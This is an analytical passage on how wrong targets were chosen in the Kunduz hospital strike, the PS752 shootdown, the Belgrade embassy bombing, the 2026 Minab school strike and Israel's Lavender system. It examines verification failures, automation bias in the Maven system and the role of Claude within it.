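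General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described how the gunship crew chose the wrong building in his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015). The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, who turned out not to need it. The crew therefore left without the usual briefing or the no-strike data that would have shown them the hospital's location. During the flight, an electronic fault cut off the aircraft's video, email and messages. Near Kunduz, the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the area.

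The aircraft's sensors were less accurate at eight miles. When the crew entered the controller's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field more than 300 metres from the intended building. A 300-metre error at that distance is an angle of about 1.3 degrees, and the same angle at two miles would have produced an error of about 75 metres. These figures are a rough guide, because Campbell does not break down the sensor error.

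The crew looked for the large building nearest the field and found the hospital. It roughly matched a description of the target that Afghan troops had given the Special Forces commander, and the controller had also described a large building near the field. But the crew was searching around the field only because of a sensor error, so the hospital's closeness to it was not evidence that they had found the right place. The crew now had two specifications, a correct position and a loose description, and the description had already led them to the wrong building.

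*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), a Military.com article, reports that the crew circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the ground team for confirmation. Several pieces of evidence could have corrected the mistake before the gunship fired.

| Warning | What people did |
|---|---|
| The coordinates pointed to an open field. | The crew looked for a large building nearby. |
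| After the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates pointed to the intended building. | The crew kept relying on the physical description. |
| The crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital. | The crew continued to treat it as the target. |
| One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. | Staff did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on the no-strike list. |

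The crew had good reason at first to suspect a position error, because they saw an empty field where there should have been a building and were flying much further out than usual. But they kept discounting the coordinates after that reason had gone. Once the aircraft was back on its original orbit, its position system pointed to a different large building from the one the crew had chosen. The crew may even have aimed at another building for a time, since the weapons returned to "the originally viewed structure", according to CENTCOM's summary.

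Asking the ground team gave the crew no independent check, because the ground commander and his controller could see neither building and relied mainly on information from their Afghan partners. When the controller confirmed the description, he was repeating the same information and had no way of testing it against the hospital. Campbell also found that the commander lacked the authority to direct the crew to fire in those circumstances.

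A different kind of read-back could have caught the error. The crew knew the coordinates of the building in their sights, because they sent them to Bagram, and the controller knew the coordinates of the building he wanted them to attack. If the crew had read out their coordinates, the controller could have compared the two positions and found a difference of about 400 metres without seeing either building.

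The staff at Bagram had the last chance to catch the error before the attack. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and NATO commands on 29 September, and officials had entered them correctly in the no-strike database. But the staff had only a minute to compare the coordinates, had no video from the aircraft, and mistakenly believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. They also had no single system for checking proposed targets against the database. Investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline, which suggests that many people shared responsibility.

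The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF began calling US officials at 2:19 or 2:20, but the ground commander and the headquarters did not realise what was happening until 2:37 or 2:38. Campbell states that the aircraft had already stopped firing, while according to CENTCOM's summary, the ground commander halted the attack. If Campbell is right, the calls did not shorten the attack, and even in CENTCOM's version the firing ended about 19 minutes after the first call.

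Afterwards, US forces began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft before take-off (CENTCOM, 2016). They also verified the coordinates of medical facilities in Afghanistan and gave MSF a direct contact at the US command centre. Preloading addresses the particular failure at Kunduz well because the database is still available when a radio or data link fails. But it is only reliable if the aircraft automatically compares the position in its sights with the list, because a crew that is sure it is looking at an enemy headquarters has little reason to check a list of hospitals.

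### A launcher that had lost north

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had launched missiles at Iraqi bases housing American troops and expected a counterattack. The weapon was an SA-15 (Tor-M1), a vehicle that carries both a radar and missiles.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the unit moved 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and that its direction system was 105 degrees out of alignment afterwards. The unit stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner departed. The operator then mistook the aircraft for a threat, failed to communicate properly with the coordination centre that was supposed to verify targets, and fired without its permission.

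The misalignment shifted every bearing on the operator's display. A radar measures an object's direction relative to the vehicle, and the system needs the vehicle's heading to convert this into a compass bearing. The airport was south-east of the unit, at a bearing of very roughly 135 degrees. Adding the 105-degree error gives 240 degrees, roughly south-west, towards Iraq. To the operator, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport would have seemed to be arriving from the direction in which Iran had just fired its missiles.

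Iranian officials have given slightly different figures for the error. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization put it at 107 degrees in a July 2020 report covered by DW. Janes found that the report's text gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees, while its map showed 56. Both are north-easterly, the direction an aircraft coming from the south-west would be heading, so they may describe the airliner's course. These differences are too small to affect the basic explanation, but they reduce confidence in the underlying records.

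Kathy Fox and Natacha Van Themsche of Canada's Transportation Safety Board criticised Iran's final report soon after its release, in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021). They called misalignment "a plausible explanation" but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it. They noted that the Iranian investigators had not explained how the misalignment happened, how well the operator was trained, or why the required communication with the command failed. They also disagreed with the Iranian board that military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident investigation.

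A second Canadian assessment, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), drew on classified intelligence. Its Forensic Team, a group of officials, concluded that the operator had probably misaligned the unit and failed to correct the error during the six hours it was deployed. The team also thought it very unlikely that the operator had authority to fire without approval, and had no information contradicting Iran's claim that he fired without it. But it rejected the idea that these mistakes alone explained the shootdown.

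Some of its objections concern the timing. In the chapter *Operator Action #1*, the team explained that an SA-15 would probably have driven itself 100 metres, which is normally too short a move to require realignment. The error is more likely after a crew brings the unit in on a trailer with its power off. The unit reportedly reached the area at about midnight, but the team found nothing to confirm that the error began then. The team also doubted that a unit on high alert would have spent over an hour on standby, when the radar is typically off.

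How long the operator had to notice the error depends on when the radar was on. If it was off until 6:07, he had only a few minutes to see other aircraft in the wrong places before Flight 752 took off. If it was on earlier, he could have watched several airliners leave the airport and appear to come from the direction of Iraq. Four flights took off immediately before Flight 752, and Fox and Van Themsche counted eight departures from Tehran between Iran's missile launch and the shootdown. Iran's claim that the radar was on standby is therefore important to its defence of everyone except the operator, and the Canadians found it one of the hardest claims to believe.

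The operator could not have found the error just by comparing aircraft on his own display, because a misaligned unit rotates the whole picture by the same angle and leaves the aircraft in the same arrangement relative to one another. He needed an outside reference, such as another radar or an aircraft whose real position he knew. Departing airliners would have been a good reference because they all took off from an airport at a known location.

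His commanders were probably better placed to notice the error. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* argues that a 105-degree error should have been obvious to the unit's immediate command. Under Iran's stated procedures, the unit had very likely been in contact with that command about earlier departures. The military also had to approve each departure, so someone in the armed forces should have known that an airliner was about to take off.

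A request for permission to fire was the last chance to catch the error with a simple comparison. If the operator had reported a target approaching from the south-west, an officer with a working radar picture should have found nothing there and an airliner to the south-east. It is not known whether anyone at the command had that picture. In *Command and Control Failures*, the Forensic Team notes that a military coordination centre had civilian radar and flight information, but Iran has not shown whether this information reached the unit or its immediate command.

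The operator also had the aircraft's height, speed and distance, which an error in north alignment does not change. The Forensic Team judged that an SA-15 in good condition should allow a trained operator to tell a large airliner from a cruise missile. The misalignment was a measurement error, but the shootdown also required an identification error and a launch without permission.

The Canadian criticism is persuasive about what Iran left unexplained but less conclusive about what happened. Much of it argues from how a competent air defence unit would normally behave, and this unit may not have been competent. Canada was also seeking reparations from Iran. However, the Forensic Team accepted the misalignment as likely even though it had good reason to be suspicious. Only Iran had full access to the records and witnesses that could have settled the remaining questions.

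### How precise the checks need to be

All three errors were large, so fairly simple checks could have caught them. Software could warn a controller whose target is within 50 metres of their own position, a gunship crew whose chosen building is at least 200 metres from the ordered coordinates, or a launcher crew whose bearings differ by at least 20 degrees from those of a neighbouring radar. Wide limits like these should produce few false alarms, which matters because crews start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. But they miss smaller errors. A 200-metre limit would not have helped if the hospital had stood 40 metres from the insurgents' building.

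It is less obvious whether the software should also be able to block the attack. Troops about to be overrun sometimes ask for fire very close to themselves, and a rule that refused every such request could get them killed. A launcher that needs a code from headquarters to fire would have protected Flight 752 if headquarters had sent none. But an enemy could disable that launcher by jamming the radio. A warning with a second confirmation seems better for the controller on the ground. The case for a firm block is much stronger for a launcher beside an international airport that is still open to airliners.

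Removing people from these chains would have had different effects. At Kandahar, a direct data link from the receiver to the bomber could have transmitted the same wrong position as the radio did. An SA-15 firing automatically on aircraft from the south-west would have used the same false bearings as the operator. But at Kunduz, a satellite-guided bomb sent to the controller's original coordinates would probably have hit the intended building and spared the hospital, because the error arose when people searched by eye. That bomb would still have depended entirely on the coordinates and on the claim about who was inside. A position check cannot detect that planners have listed a building wrongly, as they did in Belgrade in 1999.

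## Buildings wrongly listed as targets: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three journalists and injured more than 20 other people, according to the Chinese government. The bombs landed where planners had aimed them, but the planners believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. That headquarters was about 300 metres away.

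Nearly 27 years after the Belgrade bombing, in the Iranian town of Minab, American missiles hit a girls' school that US records still described as part of a naval base. The Belgrade planners were right about what the arms agency did but misidentified its building. At Minab the coordinates marked the intended building, but it had stopped being part of the base about ten years earlier. More accurate weapons would not have prevented either error.

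### The embassy in Belgrade

The day after the bombing, US defense secretary William Cohen and CIA director George Tenet called it an error in *U.S. DEEPLY REGRETS BOMBING OF CHINESE EMBASSY* (Cohen and Tenet, 1999). Tenet gave Congress a fuller explanation on 22 July. The embassy was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had nominated, as The Independent reported from the hearing, and the agency's staff did not normally produce target coordinates.

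The CIA knew the arms agency's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but not which building that was. An intelligence officer looked for it on two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and on a US government map from 1997. None showed the arms agency or had the embassy in the right place. The officer estimated the agency's position by comparing addresses on nearby streets, using a method that soldiers learn for locating distant points on a map.

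If number 40 on one street stands 400 metres from a main road, someone might guess that number 40 on the next street is also about 400 metres along. The guess works if both streets start at the main road and have plots of similar width. If the second street starts 300 metres further on, the guess is wrong by 300 metres. Tenet conceded that the method gives only an approximate location and is unsuitable for aiming bombs.

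The officer's estimate led him to the embassy, and the building's coordinates then went into the target file. Analysts can measure a building's position to within a few metres whether or not it is the right building, so the coordinates looked as reliable as any others, even though they rested on a guess about house numbers.

A check against the locations of protected buildings should have caught the mistake, but the military and intelligence databases still held the embassy's location from before its 1996 move. American officials had visited the new building several times, but nobody had entered it in the databases targeting staff used. Tenet said that database upkeep had suffered because the workforce was spread thin. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking that identified the building as an embassy.

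In June 1999 a senior State Department official explained the bombing to the Chinese government and admitted that the later reviews had been circular. The department published the explanation as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999). Reviewers had compared the coordinates on the target sheet with an analyst's database entry for the same target, and the two agreed because they had the same origin. An independent check would have started from the street address and located the arms agency some other way, for instance by asking someone who had been there.

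Before the raid, one intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency's headquarters and telephoned colleagues about it. The officer did not suspect that it was an embassy, and nobody who heard the doubt took the target off the list. Similarly, an officer on the Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, but the attack went ahead.

China did not accept this explanation, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it "goofy". The CIA had chosen only one target in the campaign, and it turned out to be an embassy. That naturally raised suspicion, but the CIA's lack of practice is also a good reason to expect such a mistake. At the same hearing as Tenet, Deputy Defense Secretary Hamre promised to change the targeting procedures (*Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, 1999).

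### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. The school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards still used, and those buildings were a lawful target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on news reports and satellite imagery, puts the number of pupils inside at between 170 and 264, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

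According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound between about 10:00 and 10:45. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room, and the third probably landed nearby. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports only two missiles.

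The number and timing of the missiles affect whether anyone could have stopped the attack partway. If the crew launched them together with fixed instructions, they all carried the same specification error and nobody had a practical chance to assess the first hit. If someone reviewed the first hit before approving the next missile, that person may have missed the best evidence that the building was full of children. Just Security treats which of these happened as a question for the investigators.

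Death counts also differ. Just Security reports that at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents were killed. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Erfan gives more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In a July 2026 letter to the Pentagon, 25 U.S. senators cited reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children.

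President Trump initially blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. It adds that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

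The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Investigators began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They reportedly submitted their report in April, and the senators asked for the full text by 20 July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished until at least after the 3 November elections. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, often through one news outlet summarising another.

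### How the old entry survived

Workers separated the school from the base gradually and in plain view. They put up a fence, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The walls were decorated in blue and pink. Just Security dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, while Erfan says the walls and entrances were finished by 2017. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

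US staff had several chances to notice the error before the strike. Accounts of these chances come from Just Security, press reports that the senators cited, and unnamed military experts in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

| Chance to correct the entry | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| The school separates from the base, 2013 to 2016. | The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the building coded as part of the military site. |
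| In 2019 an analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school. | The note goes into a digital tool with no connection to the target database. |
| Reviewers look at the site several more times in later years. | Nobody updates the target database. |
| Warnings in the system show that the intelligence is old. | Staff ignore them for "expediency". |
| Reviewers normally check planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for a computer comparison of satellite images. | It is unclear whether anyone asked for one. |

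The analyst in 2019 had noticed the error, which was the difficult part, but that knowledge did not reach the target record. Similarly, American officials had visited the new embassy in Belgrade, but no one changed its location in the databases. An analyst who spots an error needs a way to correct the target record, or at least to attach a warning that the next planner cannot miss.

The later reviews are harder to explain, but the reviewers may have been considering the whole compound. The Revolutionary Guards were still using the buildings next door, so a reviewer asked whether the site was still a naval base could have correctly answered yes. The entry described the site correctly except for one building. Asking what each building was for would have been a much better test, but it would have taken longer. No published account describes what the reviewers were asked to look for.

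The database may have contributed to the error. The Defense Intelligence Agency's main catalogue of foreign military sites has long been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1990s and depends heavily on analysts updating its entries by hand. The agency has spent years developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to take in new information automatically, but the work has run late. The senators did not name the database that held the Minab entry, although their phrase "authoritative targeting database" fits MIDB.

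A newer database would have helped only if it had been connected to the tool that held the analyst's note and someone had decided that the note outweighed the existing entry. New software can show the note and the entry on one screen, but a careless reviewer may still trust the older entry because it is official.

If the account is accurate, the reported warnings about old intelligence are its most damaging part. Staff can miss a painted playground through no great fault of their own, but once warned, they know they need to look. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, but Erfan reports that the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February and left much less time than usual to finalise targets. Both could be true if general planning took weeks but staff settled the final list in a hurry.

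### Whether anyone vetted the target

No public account establishes whether the intelligence agencies vetted the Minab site, a step commanders could skip under the 2016 rules. According to Just Security, CENTCOM officers reportedly created the strike coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data without checking it against recent imagery or intelligence. That suggests little or no vetting just before the strike, but the agencies could have vetted the site years earlier.

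If the agencies did vote, some votes would have been more useful checks than others. The Defense Intelligence Agency would have been judging a claim from its own records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with satellite imagery, could have checked the claim much more independently because the fence and sports field were visible from above. But its analysts would still have needed a recent image and a reason to look closely at that corner of the block.

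Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the failure as one of validation, meaning confirmation of the agency's data. In US doctrine that step is called vetting, and the distinction affects the remedy. A second lawyer reading the same file would still have seen the site listed as a naval base, so adding legal reviews without better intelligence would probably have achieved little.

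It is also unclear why the site stayed on the list if its intelligence was known to be older than CENTCOM allowed. Either the age limit was very long, an earlier review had renewed the entry, or staff overrode the rule. The explanation is presumably in the unpublished investigation.

### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the main software that US forces use to manage targets. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*).

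Maven combines data from many sources on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, satellite images and intelligence documents. Computer-vision programs find possible targets in images and put yellow boxes around them for analysts to confirm or reject. The map can also show friendly forces and protected places such as hospitals and schools, but a school appears as protected only if someone has recorded it as a school.

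A user can then select a target and compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. Maven ranks the options, and the user can order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work had previously needed eight or nine systems, and that people moved data between them by hand. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the military's data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

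A single system could have helped at Minab, because the 2019 note was in a separate tool that target planners did not see. But it also lets a wrong entry travel further with less handling by staff. Staff who copy a target from one system to another sometimes notice something odd, but they also introduce new mistakes, like the clerk who swapped two digits, so the older method was not a reliable safeguard.

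Maven has made targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

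### What Claude does inside Maven

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would make Claude available on classified networks, and Maven has since used Claude for its language functions. Users can ask questions in ordinary English and have the model search or summarise documents. According to CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven said language models can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, look for patterns in thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action.

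Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that Maven could work without. Maven's computer vision and damage assessment came before Claude. Citing the journalist Shashank Joshi, the article says that Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps coordinate the other parts of the system. It also quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "pick targets" in Iran. These accounts are compatible if the Post meant Maven as a whole, and many early reports did not distinguish Claude from Maven.

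Summarising and recommending also overlap somewhat in practice. A summary of a target file that omits a line about a playground could influence a planner as much as a recommendation would. But there is no public evidence that anyone used Claude on the Minab file, or that Claude wrote anything about the school. The old entry was made years before the military had access to Claude, so Claude cannot have caused the original mistake.

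At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a separate dispute over contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic had refused to drop the terms, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked that label in August. The dispute drew attention to Claude after the strike, but it has little bearing on how the school came to be listed as a target.

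### Whether AI was to blame

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were responsible. They said the compound would have come from a list the military had built up over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Officials also said an AI error was unlikely, according to Just Security. These accounts convincingly explain where the mistake began, but they explain less about why nobody caught it in February 2026, when staff were using Maven to prepare the strikes.

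Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided the error. A computer can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and an internet search could have found the school, which Reuters found in a scan of Iranian business listings. The argument is plausible for software set up to look for evidence that a target is wrongly listed. But a program that ranks missiles by flight time will not search for schools unless its designers program it to, and computer vision that looks for tanks may not flag a painted sports field.

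Bloomberg's September investigation described a larger role for AI. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Relying on Maven in this way would be a clear case of automation bias.

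Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may be right on both points, but its position makes the staff's reported assumption more worrying. If analysts left the search for bad intelligence to Maven, and Palantir did not regard that search as a function of its software, nobody was doing it. A written statement of which checks the software does and does not perform could have exposed the gap before the war.

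Reports that warnings were ignored are difficult to reconcile with reports that Maven flagged nothing. The warnings may have come from another system, or they may have been routine notices about the date of the intelligence, while staff expected Maven to find contradictions in its content. If the warnings did appear in Maven, the software partly worked and people overrode it. How blame is divided depends considerably on which account is right.

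Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. "Recommended" could mean that computer vision wrongly identified the building as military. More likely, given the long-standing entry, Maven showed planners a site already in the database. In that case the recommendation added no new evidence, although a tired planner might have taken it as a second opinion. Just Security similarly warns that software may have "laundered" the old classification by making it appear to be backed by analysis.

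Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Pentagon policy requires people to select targets, but that doesn't settle the argument. A person who approves a target labelled "naval base" can refuse but needs a reason to, much like the approver who sees only "hostile missile" on a radar screen.

### Speed and the time to check

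Critics focus more on speed than on any particular machine error. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting run faster than people could confirm its steps. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. With 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average is one every 86 seconds.

That average overstates the difficulty for fixed targets, because staff can review them before the first missile leaves. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare a building with a recent image and search for it online. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. In a cell of 20, each person would need 25 hours. The work was feasible for a military that had planned for it, and it would have cost little compared with 1,000 strikes. But a cell that has shrunk to 20 people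 because the software is efficient may have nobody to spare for these checks.

Supporters of Maven can reasonably reply that the software frees time for this work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If Maven halves the gathering time and the number of targets stays the same, analysts can spend more than half their time on analysis. But each target gets no more attention than before if commanders use the saved time to double the number of targets. Commanders seem to have chosen more targets on the first day of the Iran war.

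There is little measured evidence on whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but its figures cover speed and staffing. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. A rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software made individual strikes worse, because deaths can also rise when forces carry out more strikes. A useful study would compare the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing with and without Maven, for similar kinds of target.

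Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He argued that if AI copies the existing process, it can make such errors happen faster. He was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides. Both bombings fit his account of unchallenged assumptions. The Belgrade error involved no AI and only one target, supplied by an agency new to the work, but it still passed every review.

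### What changed after Minab

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added publicly available information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir said the new functions could flag inaccuracies "that human review missed", according to Erfan.

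The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because a business listing or a school website does not come from the Defense Intelligence Agency's records and can contradict them. If Maven checked only the existing file, it might detect an old date or two conflicting entries, but it would miss the error if the file consistently described a naval base. Public information has gaps, particularly in places where few people are online, and an enemy could plant a false listing to protect a real base.

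The new warnings will help only if people act on them. Suppose 10 of 10,000 listed targets are wrong, and the software flags nine of those ten but also flags 5 per cent of the correct ones. Staff would see about 509 warnings, of which roughly one in 57 would be real. A team under pressure could easily start dismissing them, as staff reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence. These numbers are invented, and no error rates for the new functions appear to be public. But wrong entries are probably rare enough that most warnings will be false even if the software works well.

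A sensible response would be to sort the warnings by what they imply. A possible school inside the blast area calls for rechecking the imagery before anyone approves the strike, while an old date on the file of a remote radar station may not. A false warning also does much less harm when the target is a fixed building than when it is an incoming missile, because the building will usually still be there the next day.

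Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes. The software also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. This limit is sensible because a program that could delete entries could also delete real targets, either by mistake or because an enemy had fooled it. But it means that a warning in Maven may prevent one planned strike on a school without changing the old entry. Until an analyst corrects the entry at its source, another planner could copy the school into a new target list.

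## Target lists produced by software: Lavender in Gaza

Analysts put the Belgrade embassy and the Minab school on target lists one building at a time. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used a program called Lavender to list tens of thousands of people. Lavender worked from a description of what militants have in common, and officers decided how closely a person had to match it. One mistake in the description could therefore wrongly put hundreds of people on the list.

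Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham published jointly with the magazine's sister publication, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described how they had used AI to find targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military disputes much of their account.

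The report also covers two related systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings to attack. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people on the target list and alerts officers when those people enter their family homes.

### From a description to a list of names

According to the officers, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group. Its developers supplied data on known members, and the program identified features these people shared and searched for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine. The book's examples of useful features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. A family that has fled its home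 in wartime could easily have all three.

Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, according to Woodcock and Rehak in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their research on Lavender and the law of war. The developers have examples of confirmed militants but treat everyone else as unknown, because nobody has investigated most of the population. A high score therefore means only that someone resembles the known militants. To find out how many high scorers are civilians, staff have to investigate some of them by hand.

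Someone must choose a cut-off score before the list has any names on it. That choice is part of the target specification because it sets how closely a person must resemble known militants to be listed. Suppose a district has 10,000 residents, of whom 200 are militants, and the software scores every resident.

| Cut-off | Militants listed | Others listed | Names on the list | Share of names that are wrong |
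|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 80 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 70 | 180 | 220 | 400 | 55% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 doubles the list, but 170 of the 200 new names are wrong, because most of the militants are already listed at a cut-off of 80 and the people with middling scores are mostly civilians. But at a cut-off of 90, the list misses half the militants.

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, staff attacked at a lower cut-off because their superiors kept demanding more. The prime minister also pressed for more targets, according to a newspaper account retold in Ben Daniel's opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). In that account, he asked at a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff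 replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total presumably covers targets of every kind, not only people listed by Lavender.

### What the reported figures rest on

Four of the six officers told +972 that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants and potential targets. B. described this as a peak and said the number changed all the time, depending on the cut-off. Nobody has published how many of these people the air force attacked.

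The 10 per cent error rate has a better basis than the other figures. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without checking why each name was on it. Sampling is a sensible way to test a list this long. If the staff checked 400 names and found 40 wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people on a list of 37,000.

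But that calculation assumes the sample and the longer list used the same cut-off. If officers lowered the cut-off after the test, the error rate probably rose, as in the invented district. The calculation also depends on what the staff counted as correct. +972 writes that the staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. If they counted Hamas police officers as correct results, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were not fighters.

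B. gave the figure of 20 seconds per name when describing his own work. He said he did dozens of these checks a day. Sixty would take 20 minutes, so he could have spent longer on each one unless his other duties filled the day. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets explain such short reviews. The officers' accounts suggest that keeping reviews short was also a deliberate choice. One officer argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that the army should accept the software's margin of error.

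B. defended the software on other grounds, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is reasonable, because angry and grieving officers might well have produced a worse list. Testing it would require an error rate for names that people chose without Lavender, which +972 does not provide.

The officers also disagree about how long this went on. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Yet the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks in, and another officer said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, the army largely stopped these attacks just as it dropped the fuller checks. This disagreement makes it hard to estimate how many people died because the army dropped those checks.

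### Why checking a person's sex was not enough

The officers said that for suspected junior militants, the only identity check was whether the person was male. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said a reviewer could usually tell the person's sex from the voice.

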